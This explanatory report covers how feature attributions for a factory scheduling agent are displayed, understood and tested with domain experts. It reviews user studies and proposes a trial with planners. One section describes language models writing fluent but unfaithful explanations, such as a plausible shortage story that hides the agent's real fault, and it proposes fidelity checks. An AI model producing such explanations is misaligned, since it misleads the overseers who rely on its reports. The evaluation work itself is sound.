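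According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal and mechanistic methods, which study a network's internal workings, seem to come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than other interpretability methods do. They more often state hypotheses that are weakly or moderately falsifiable, but structural limitations still keep current causal methods from fully meeting the standard. The paper asks for predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure. A team can apply the same standard to a chart by adding a claim that an engineer can test in a minute, such as "with twice as much of product 8 in the buffer, the agent would have continued with product 5".

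Numbers make this kind of testing routine, because an engineer can use them to compare two versions of the agent, count how many attributions have the predicted sign, or set an alert. Fischer and colleagues consider this the main advantage of Input × Gradient and suggest an alert based on the 68–95–99.7 rule. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 99.7% of values are within three standard deviations of the average, so a value further out deserves attention.

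For the scheduling agent, this rule would cause too many false alarms. A week has 300 decisions with 33 features each, or 9,900 attributions for the chosen actions. Even if nothing were wrong and the values followed a bell curve, about 27 would trigger an alert. Grouping the features into ten would reduce this to about eight. The real values won't follow a bell curve, because Input × Gradient gives most of the last-product flags exactly zero. Switches are also rare, so many alerts would only show the planner that the agent had switched products. It would be better to simulate many normal weeks and set separate limits for switches and continued runs.

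Numbers can also look more precise than they are. If a SHAP value changes from 0.183 to 0.171 when the engineer draws a different background sample, the third decimal place is meaningless and the second is doubtful. The engineer can repeat the calculation with a few different samples and show only the digits that stay the same.

In Vouros's view, detailed numerical assessments don't give operators the qualitative understanding they need, even in a visualization, so neither a table of 33 numbers nor a chart of them would be enough. Operators should be able to state the agent's reasons accurately, in the terms and symbols they use at work, and to judge how likely the agent is to act a certain way in other situations. By this standard, "it stays with one product until another runs short" is more useful than any list of attributions. This is an argument about what operators need, not an experimental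 result. A sentence like this still has to be true, and the best way to check it is against the numbers.

The engineer can reduce this trade-off by storing the attributions as numbers, running the tests on those numbers, and giving the planner a chart or a sentence made from the same record.

### How well people read SHAP charts

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots on 546 people in two experiments. The participants had at least a bachelor's degree but were not specialists. The charts explained house prices predicted from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each person saw two of the three chart types and answered nine questions about each: two on which features mattered most, four on positive and negative effects, and three on how contributions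 add up.

Collaris and colleagues expected the more elaborate plots to help, particularly with the questions about adding up. Their first experiment had 267 participants. The table shows a typical participant's chance of answering correctly, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87% | 88% | 77% |
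| Positive and negative effects | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding up contributions | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The differences between bar charts and waterfall plots in this table are not statistically significant. People did worse on the basic questions with the force plot, took longer to answer them, and found the plot less informative. In the second experiment, 279 new participants saw a waterfall plot redesigned to run from top to bottom and a force plot redesigned to show positive contributions on the right. Neither redesign clearly improved the results, although the force plot's disadvantage seemed smaller. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots.

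For a planner who will use the same display every day, the order effects may matter more than the averages. The force plot's disadvantage largely disappeared when people saw it second, after practising on another chart. With charts seen second, people also did slightly better on the harder questions using the waterfall plot than the bar chart. A few weeks of use might reduce the differences further. But nobody did much better with a complicated plot, so there is little reason to make planners learn one.

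The more serious problem affected all three charts. Two questions were about what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP values don't show this, so the correct answer was that the chart doesn't either. Yet 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall according to the feature's attribution. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people used common sense, for example that more crime lowers house prices, and assumed that the model worked the same way.

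A planner could make the same mistake with buffer levels, and knowing the plant well might make it more likely. In the combined data, participants who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers.

In *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Cunha (2025) also found that the SHAP library's standard plots can confuse people, including those with a background in mathematics or statistics. Cunha then asked visualization researchers to help redesign the plots. The new displays add the distribution of each feature's values to the usual bars. With these displays, a planner at the factory could see that a buffer duration of 0.174 is unusually low, which the attribution bar alone doesn't show.

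In an online survey, 206 clinicians compared three displays of SHAP values over time for a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will soon need intubation. They considered a heatmap more useful and better suited to their work than a bar chart or a force plot. This is a good reason to try heatmaps when the timing of changes matters, as it does in a week's schedule, but it doesn't show that the clinicians understood the heatmap better.

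### Text feels clearer than charts

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, measured both how well people thought they understood an explanation and how well they actually did. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Everyone saw SHAP values as a chart. Half also saw a simpler attribution called Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as text.

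Occlusion-1 sets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and measures how much the prediction changes. For a 65-year-old smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9%, according to one line of the text, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.793% compared with no difficulty.

Participants rated their own understanding from 0 to 10.

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
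|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Both the public and the students felt they understood the Occlusion-1 text significantly better than the SHAP chart. The Occlusion-1 chart had no significant advantage over the SHAP chart, which suggests that the wording helped more than the simpler method. Comparing the two versions of Occlusion-1 tests format most directly, because their content is identical. The public rated the text higher, but the students rated the two about equally. Rago and colleagues did not include a text version of SHAP because they could not find a simple wording that represented it fairly.

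Trust followed a different pattern. The public trusted the Occlusion-1 text more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart.

To measure actual understanding, Rago and colleagues asked participants to pick the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four descriptions. Guessing would give 25% correct answers. Only the medical students did reliably better, and only for Occlusion-1, where they got about 39% right. The two methods did not differ significantly. Yet participants could find the largest number without knowing what it measured. Among the public, 72% correctly named the most important feature at least three times out of four, as did 86% of the students.

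The six percentages in the example text add up to about 108, although the patient's total risk is 31.9%. Each one is correct, because the risk factors reinforce each other, so removing any one of them would greatly reduce the risk. But a reader who takes the percentages for shares of the total risk will be badly wrong, and the three decimal places make that misreading seem more reliable than it is.

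In a study by Szymanski and colleagues, cited by Rago and colleagues, lay users preferred visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than text. So people's preferences are a poor guide to which format they will understand. When a team tries out displays with planners, it should ask which one they like, how sure they are of their reading, and what a particular bar or number means, and keep the three results separate. The team needs a different test to find out whether a display also improves the planners' decisions.

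### Sentences written by language models

A program can write simple explanations by using the stored attributions to fill in a template such as "The agent switched to [product] mainly because [feature] was [low or high]." Templates are reliable but repetitive, and they can't answer follow-up questions. Large language models can vary the wording and answer follow-up questions, so researchers have started to use them to put attributions into words.

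In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for an agent that controls two pumps and four connected water tanks. A user types a question, and a language model chooses whether to answer it with feature attributions, expected outcomes or a counterfactual. The system runs the matching tool (DeepSHAP for attributions), and another language model explains the resulting plot using a description of the tanks.

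For one decision, the system's explanation was that pump 1 responded mainly to the error in tank 2's water level, and pump 2 to the error in tank 1's. The levels depend on each other because water from the pumps reaches several tanks, but an operator might mistake this pattern for a fault. The reason for it is easier to explain in text than in a bar chart.

With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right type of tool for 96.6% of 90 test questions, and for 97.5% when the instructions included examples. These figures don't measure whether the explanations were correct. Kim and colleagues judged the wording of a few examples themselves and found it accurate.

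Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, evaluated text explanations written by seven language models. The models explained the decisions of agents in two simple simulations, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Each model received the state, the action, the attributions and a description of the task. Human experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness (correct reasoning about the action and the goal) and for fidelity (use of the features with the largest attributions).

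| Model, landing task, single attempt | Soundness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The three large general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLaMA 405B and GPT-4o) got the lowest score on 27% to 42% of their explanations. A typical error would be to write that the agent fired the left engine to correct a tilt to the right, when that engine corrects a tilt to the left. When the models criticised and rewrote their explanations, the error rate fell to under 7% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on 500 examples per task raised the smallest model's soundness to 1.90.

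All seven models are now out of date, and the two that reasoned at length before answering already made almost no mistakes, so current models would probably have lower error rates on tasks this simple. But each task had only 15 test states, and a model that gets 18% of explanations wrong would have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 15 right. The landing task also has only eight features, compared with 33 at the factory.

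A more lasting problem is that the scoring gives zero for soundness, and therefore zero for fidelity, to any explanation that contradicts the agent's goal. This is reasonable only if the agent always acts sensibly. Suppose the scheduling agent switched to product 8 because of a meaningless quirk in the fill level. A truthful explanation would score badly, while a fluent story about an approaching shortage might score well. A language model can easily produce such a story from general knowledge of how factories work, and the story would hide the kind of fault that planners need to see.

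An engineer can test for this by giving the language model altered attributions, such as by swapping the values for buffer duration and fill level. If the explanation hardly changes, the model is relying on its general knowledge instead of the attributions. In daily use, a simple program can check that every feature in the text is among the largest attributions and has the right direction, and use a template sentence if the check fails. Asking another language model to approve each text is less reliable. In Belouadah and colleagues' initial comparison, a panel of three models gave the same score as the human experts just over 72% of the time.

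### Choose the form by task

During live supervision, a planner has seconds to judge a changeover and needs one sentence, plus a bar chart of about five features on request. A template is enough to produce the sentence. The bars should show how each feature affected the choice of product 8 over product 5. Their two sides should be labelled "for switching" and "for continuing", because "positive" and "negative" require the planner to remember which output the chart explains. Current stock and demand should appear next to the bars, and the attributions should have no decimals. The chart also needs a short note that the bars don't predict the effect of a change in stock, with a link to the simulator, where planners can test one.

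A planner reviewing a whole week's plan needs to find the decisions worth discussing. A heatmap with ten grouped features and 300 decisions has 3,000 cells, which fit on a screen if the switches are clearly marked. The actual buffer levels belong directly below it, so that the planner can see whether a change in colour coincides with a change in the plant. Scatter plots help with recurring questions, such as how low a buffer usually gets before the agent responds. A language model can also be useful because the planner has time to ask follow-up questions and check the answers.

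An auditor needs the stored numbers, the version of the agent, the method, the output it explained and the background data. The main document should be a table of the predictions the team made in advance and how often the attributions matched them. Charts can illustrate the table if the team chose the examples by a fixed rule, such as every tenth switch, so nobody can pick only the convincing ones. If planners saw generated text, the audit file should contain its exact wording next to the attributions it was based on.

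## Test whether the explanation helps the experts

A planner may like the new chart, read every bar correctly and still accept the same bad changeovers. Tests of faithfulness and questions about what a bar means can't rule this out, because they don't measure the decisions the explanation is supposed to improve. To find out, the team has to let planners judge plans with and without the explanation and compare the results.

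### Tests with experts, with lay people and without people

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do their real task in the setting where they will use the system. At the factory, planners would review the agent's schedules and change them where they disagree. In a human-grounded evaluation, participants, often lay people recruited online, do a simplified task. A functionally grounded evaluation involves only calculations, such as masking a feature to see whether the agent's decision changes.

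Tests that don't involve experts are useful as filters. A computer can check thousands of attributions overnight, and a few dozen online participants can show that a chart's labels are confusing before any planner spends an afternoon on it. But a good result in these tests is only weak evidence that an explanation will help planners in the factory. In *Contextualizing the “Why”* (2024), for example, 49 people looked at predictions of which *Titanic* passengers survived and rated SHAP and three other formats for satisfaction and mental effort. They had no decisions to make, so their ratings can't show whether any of the formats would improve decisions.

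Besides expert participants, Amarasinghe and colleagues ask for real data, a measure of success that matches the organisation's goals, and a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation. They criticise an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with an AI system and its SHAP explanations than on their own. But nobody used the system without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the whole improvement.

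### Measure decisions before opinions

The obvious outcome is the number of correct decisions, but some errors cost far more than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues studied analysts who look for fraudulent orders at an online retailer, and measured what the errors cost:

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue possible with perfect decisions

Suppose, using invented figures, that blocking a genuine order costs the retailer 70% of the order's value, because some customers never come back, and that approving a fraudulent order costs twice its value. Approving one fraudulent $1,000 order then costs as much as blocking about 29 genuine $100 orders, but an accuracy score would treat the first as one error and the second as 29. The equivalent measure at the factory is the idle time a decision causes, with setup effort as the tie-breaker.

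It is also tempting to count how often people accept the advice. In this made-up example, a planner reviews 20 plans, five of them faulty:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted, out of 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Faulty plans accepted, out of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All plans accepted | 13 | 19 |
| Correct decisions, out of 20 | 16 | 16 |

Acceptance rises by almost half, but the planner makes no more correct decisions. If faulty plans are expensive, the factory is worse off.

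Researchers therefore try to measure whether people rely on a system when they should. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define appropriate reliance as following the model when it is better than the person and not following it when it is worse. Over-reliance means following a worse model, and under-reliance means ignoring a better one. To apply this definition, researchers must estimate what the person would have done alone, so the test must include some decisions made without the model's advice.

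Another common measure is forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A planner who can predict the agent will notice sooner when it behaves oddly. But predicting the agent isn't the planner's job, and Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which doing well at forward simulation did not predict doing well at the real task. Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret on its own, because a faster decision may mean that the chart was clear or that the planner stopped checking.

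Satisfaction and trust are the weakest substitutes. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict their performance, and Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that explanations can lead people to trust a biased model. High trust is only desirable if the system is trustworthy. Ratings are still useful for finding charts that planners dislike and so won't open, but a high rating doesn't show that a chart helps them.

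### What explanations did to clinicians' decisions

Most of the detailed evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine*, involved 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions on short written cases before and after seeing an AI system's advice. The system presented its results alone, with SHAP, or with a clinical explanation, using each format for six cases. Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with either other format.

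This result suggests that reasons given in the field's own terms persuade people better than attributions do, which counts against giving experts only a SHAP chart. But the trial compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the final decisions were right. If some of the advice had been wrong, the most persuasive format could have done the most harm.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants with and without recommendations. When the recommendation was correct, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation, the clinicians' accuracy was 0.262, compared with 0.357 when they had no recommendation. The wrong advice itself may account for part of that drop, because the comparison is with no advice rather than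 with the same advice unexplained. Even so, one of the main reasons to give clinicians an explanation is to protect them from wrong advice, and this one did not.

The experiment closest to the factory's situation combined domain experts, feature importance and a reinforcement learning system. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports how 86 intensive care doctors set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor worked through 16 cases. Some came with no advice, some with the doses that other doctors had chosen, some with a suggestion from the AI Clinician, the reinforcement learning system, and some with that suggestion and the features most important to it.

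The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors chose without advice, compared with 85 ml per hour when the suggestion came with an explanation. For the other drug, the two shifts were the same. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition. Several said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

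Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanation added little. This is right about its average influence on doctors' decisions, but they couldn't measure whether those decisions improved, because sepsis has no agreed correct dose. The average shift could stay the same even if the explanation made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports a smaller experiment by the same group (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues). Nineteen intensive care physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked while they treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. They received dose recommendations, some deliberately unsafe, along with four explanations, one of which was feature importance. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all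 of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations did not clearly increase, although the sample was too small to rule out an increase.

The experiment also had a design flaw that other teams should avoid. Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so physicians could not have found the fault by studying them. The result shows where physicians look when something seems wrong, but it does not fairly test whether genuine explanations would help them spot bad advice.

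Nicolson and colleagues could measure errors directly because their task had a right answer. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images the model had learned from. This staged design can be used for any kind of explanation, though the one tested here wasn't a feature attribution.

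| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimate produced nearly all the improvement, and none of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. On the other hand, the explanations always came last, so practice may have improved the final figures.

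Individual participants varied widely around these averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who said the explanations helped them did tend to improve, unlike the intensive care doctors. That is a reason to ask planners for their opinions too, but not to rely on those opinions alone.

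Expertise may protect people from being misled. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, and found that explanations increased over-reliance among the lay people, while the physicians were more resilient. The lead author, Orson Xu, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". A test with online volunteers may therefore exaggerate the danger for planners, just as it may exaggerate the benefit. But experts can still be misled. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

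Some evidence is more favourable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explained advice. One of its comparisons shows why a trial should also measure what people do next. For patients who did not have strep throat, participants recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of cases when the AI system showed feature contributions, 45% when it showed general performance figures for the AI instead, and 30% when they used the Centor score, a standard clinical scoring rule. The versions of the AI system did not differ significantly from each other, so this effect on testing can't be credited to the feature contributions.

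Experts may also accept only part of a recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive care clinicians explained treatment recommendations for real sepsis cases. The explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another. A planner might likewise agree that product 8 is urgent but finish one more lot of product 5 first. A trial that offers only "accept" and "reject" buttons would not record this partial agreement.

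### A benefit for fraud analysts that disappeared

Two fraud-detection studies show why test design matters, because they gave the same professional analysts the same task and reached opposite conclusions. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues had three analysts review payments that the retailer's model was uncertain about. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or both with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for models built from decision trees). Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explanations.

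Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' daily work:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent transactions | 50%, artificially balanced | 15%, the actual rate |
| Measure of success | Accuracy and similar scores | Revenue lost through errors |
| Options | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
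| Extra controls | None | Random explanations and irrelevant explanations |
| Transactions per condition | 200 to 300 | 500 |

This time, they found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods helped. They had changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit, but the change in the share of fraud is a plausible cause. A chart that makes analysts more suspicious will help them catch many frauds when half of all transactions are fraudulent, but when only 15% are, their suspicion will fall mostly on honest customers.

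The extra controls are worth copying because people may slow down and think harder when there is a chart on the screen, whatever it contains. If a random chart helps as much as a real one, the attributions aren't responsible for the improvement. Nagendran and colleagues describe evidence of such an effect from an experiment outside medicine, in which people moved further towards advice that came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor.

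The null result comes from many transactions but only three analysts, too few to represent the profession. They may also have been too experienced to benefit from the explanations. If that's why there was no effect, planners might not benefit either, since they are also few and experienced.

### Experts who set the chart aside

These experiments measure outcomes but don't show how experts read an attribution. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, interviewed 39 people about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or not. The three groups were mushroom experts, students with experience in data analysis, and students from the social sciences and humanities. They all thought aloud while looking at SHAP and LIME charts, rules, counterfactuals and plots of the data.

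The students tried to decode the charts and mostly got no further. Some trusted the AI so much that they were ready to give up their own knowledge of mushrooms. The experts used the charts to judge the data behind the model. They agreed that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and they considered many of the listed features useless for identifying one. When a chart contradicted what they knew, they stopped interpreting it. Some experts skipped the chart and talked about mushroom biology, either because they couldn't read it or saw no point in reading it.

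In the questionnaire, the same experts described the explanations as fairly legible and understandable, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown what happened in the interviews.

The experts' reaction is useful before launch because it reveals gaps in the model's data. During live supervision, however, an expert who dismisses the chart learns nothing about the particular decision. Planners know their agent's features well, but they may still dismiss a chart that leaves out criticality.

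Experts may understand a chart and still not use it. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians and nurses answered all the questions about a feature importance chart correctly, but the nurses said that nursing staff probably wouldn't use it, and the physicians wondered what to do with the information. Cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* were much more positive about SHAP once someone had explained the axis. Many liked it because it agreed with their clinical experience, but that agreement doesn't help them when the model is wrong.

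### User studies of reinforcement learning agents

Apart from the two studies of intensive care doctors, the reinforcement learning experiments here mainly involved students and online volunteers. These experiments are still useful because they test explanations that go beyond feature attributions.

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) developed a method that searches an agent's recent past for a different sequence of actions that would have avoided a failure. They tested it with 60 online participants, using a simulated car on a motorway. One group saw crashes with explanations such as "the car should have slowed down here". The other group saw which action to change but not what to change it to. After ten examples, both groups tried to diagnose new crashes without explanations.

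The extra information didn't improve performance. The first group identified the decisive action in 42.6% of cases and the second in 42.2%. They found a correction that worked in 17.0% and 18.5% of cases, respectively. The first group still rated its explanations as more useful and felt significantly more confident about understanding the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying, and suspect that the task was too complex for non-experts. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations in general were useless.

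Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) had a much better result in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will change after an action. They trained a second one to run in reverse and generate a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to do what the user wanted. Seventy online participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple video game because somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object.

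Participants who saw the generated pictures identified the cause in 64.9% of cases, against 26.5% for those who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The group with generated pictures also reported less mental effort and took no longer. This is strong evidence that an explanation can help people find a fault, though the task suited the method very well. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained agents that could not cope with change, and the pictures showed roughly what the kitchen looked like before the change, so participants could find the fault largely by looking for differences. A planner might benefit in the same way from seeing the buffer levels that the agent would have needed to continue with product 5.

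In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues ran three studies on safety with 270 students and online participants. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Some participants saw a local explanation, which gave the expected reward and risk at particular moments. Others saw a global explanation, which graphed the agent's overall strategy. The rest saw xSRL, which adds the reward and risk figures to the graph. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

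| Explanation | Correct answers, agents without protection | Correct answers, agents with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The figures support only the conclusion that the graph helped and the numbers added little to it, though Shefin and colleagues take them as confirmation that the combination works best. The combination also had no consistent advantage when participants had to pick the safer of two agents. For one safety mechanism, 83% chose correctly with the graph alone and 70% with xSRL. For another, 93% chose correctly with the local explanation, slightly more than with the graph or xSRL. None of the participants had to supervise an agent, and there was no group without explanations.

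People understood an agent better when they saw how its decisions were connected. This gives some support for showing the factory's planners, before launch, a view of the whole week, even if the live display covers only one changeover.

### What remains of the usual recommendation

Feature-based explanations are recommended for domain experts because they use familiar features and are easy to read. The experiments do little to contradict this, since many experts could read the charts and some liked them. But they don't show that reading the charts led to better decisions. Intensive care doctors followed the advice to the same extent with and without feature importance, and fraud analysts gained nothing from the explanations once the test resembled their work. Decisions about antidepressants were worse when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation.

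Defenders of attributions can reply, with some support, that these results reflect poor presentation, too little training or an unsuitable task. The clinical explanation in the 2025 trial was more persuasive than SHAP, so presentation matters at least for acceptance. Cardiovascular staff understood the SHAP axis after a brief introduction, so training can remove some confusion. On the task, Nagendran and colleagues suggest that their doctors may already have followed the AI's advice as far as they were willing to, so the explanation could add nothing.

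But if a team can blame every failure on the chart, the training or the task, no experiment will ever count against attributions. Blaming one of these is acceptable if the team also makes a prediction it can test, for example that attributions will help once planners have had an hour of practice and a chart that compares product 8 with product 5. The fraud study is harder to dismiss than the others because the analysts were doing their own job on real transactions.

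None of this affects engineers who use attributions to look for faults. Switching to DeepSHAP or KernelSHAP wouldn't solve the problem, which is how people use the numbers. The recommendation is reasonable as a choice of what to try first, but it doesn't justify putting a chart on a planner's screen and counting it as a safeguard.

### A trial for the production planners

Suppose the company can recruit eight planners, from several plants if necessary. Each planner judges 160 situations from simulated weeks over several sessions, spending about a minute on each situation. In every situation, the planner can accept the agent's next lot, choose another product, postpone a switch, or ask an engineer for a simulation. The simulation takes time, as it would at work.

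The planners work under four conditions, with 40 situations in each:

1. **No advice:** The screen shows the stock, demand and criticality of every product.
2. **Advice:** The screen also shows the agent's choice.
3. **Advice and explanation:** A chart of about five features compares the agent's choice with the main alternative, and a sentence describes how the reward weighs setups.
4. **Advice and a mismatched chart:** The chart looks the same but belongs to another decision in favour of the same product. The planners learn about this after the trial.

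Every condition has to show stock, demand and criticality. Otherwise the chart could appear to help when the benefit came from information that a plain table would have supplied. Each situation appears under every condition, with different planners for each, and the order of the conditions also varies. All planners first get an hour of practice with feedback.

About 15% of the agent's choices should be faulty, which makes 24 per planner and six per condition. The real rate may be lower, but a trial with one faulty plan per person would reveal nothing about over-reliance. The faults should be of three types:

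- **A wrong input:** The data show an empty buffer for product 8, although the station has just made three lots of it. The chart should point straight to the suspicious figure.
- **A bad habit:** Engineers train an agent that relies on the buffer's overall fill level when it should look at individual products. The chart should show fill level as a main reason.
- **Wrong priorities:** The reward gives too little weight to setups, so the agent switches too often. Attributions probably won't reveal this, and the trial should find out whether a sensible-looking chart reassures planners when it shouldn't.

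The engineers must compute each explanation from the faulty agent or the faulty data. If they only swapped the recommended product and kept the old chart, they would repeat the eye-tracking study's problem.

The simulator scores a decision by playing out the rest of the week after the planner's choice and after each alternative, with a sound agent making all later decisions. The best choice is the one with the least idle time, and ties go to the one with the least setup effort.

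| Outcome | Measure | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | Idle time beyond that of the best choice | No less than with advice alone |
| Over-reliance | Share of faulty choices accepted | Higher than with advice alone |
| Under-reliance | Share of sound choices replaced by worse ones | Higher than with advice alone |
| Effect of the content | Idle time with the real and the mismatched chart | No difference between them |
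| Ability to predict the agent | Correct predictions in new situations, without a chart | No better after practice with the real chart than with the mismatched one |
| Time | Seconds per decision | Longer, with no saving in idle time |

The prediction test needs a separate session in which half of the planners have practised with one type of chart and half with the other. The questionnaire should cover satisfaction and confidence, but a chart that fails on idle time should be rejected even if planners rate it highly.

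Eight planners produce 48 decisions on faulty choices in each condition. If they catch 50% of the faults with advice alone, a trial of this size would usually detect a rise to 75% but would probably miss a rise to 60%. A non-significant result would therefore not prove that the chart is useless. Before the trial, the planners should state the smallest saving in idle time that would make the chart worth having. If the plausible range of savings lies entirely below that figure, the company should drop the chart from live supervision. If the range is too wide to tell, the company needs more cases.

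If planners clearly accept more faulty choices with the explanation than without it, the team should remove the chart from the live screen, whatever the average saving, because the planners are there to catch such choices. The team should also look at each planner's results separately, because the ultrasound study found that the same explanation helped some people and hindered others. A second round of testing after a month of daily use would show whether practice changes the outcome.
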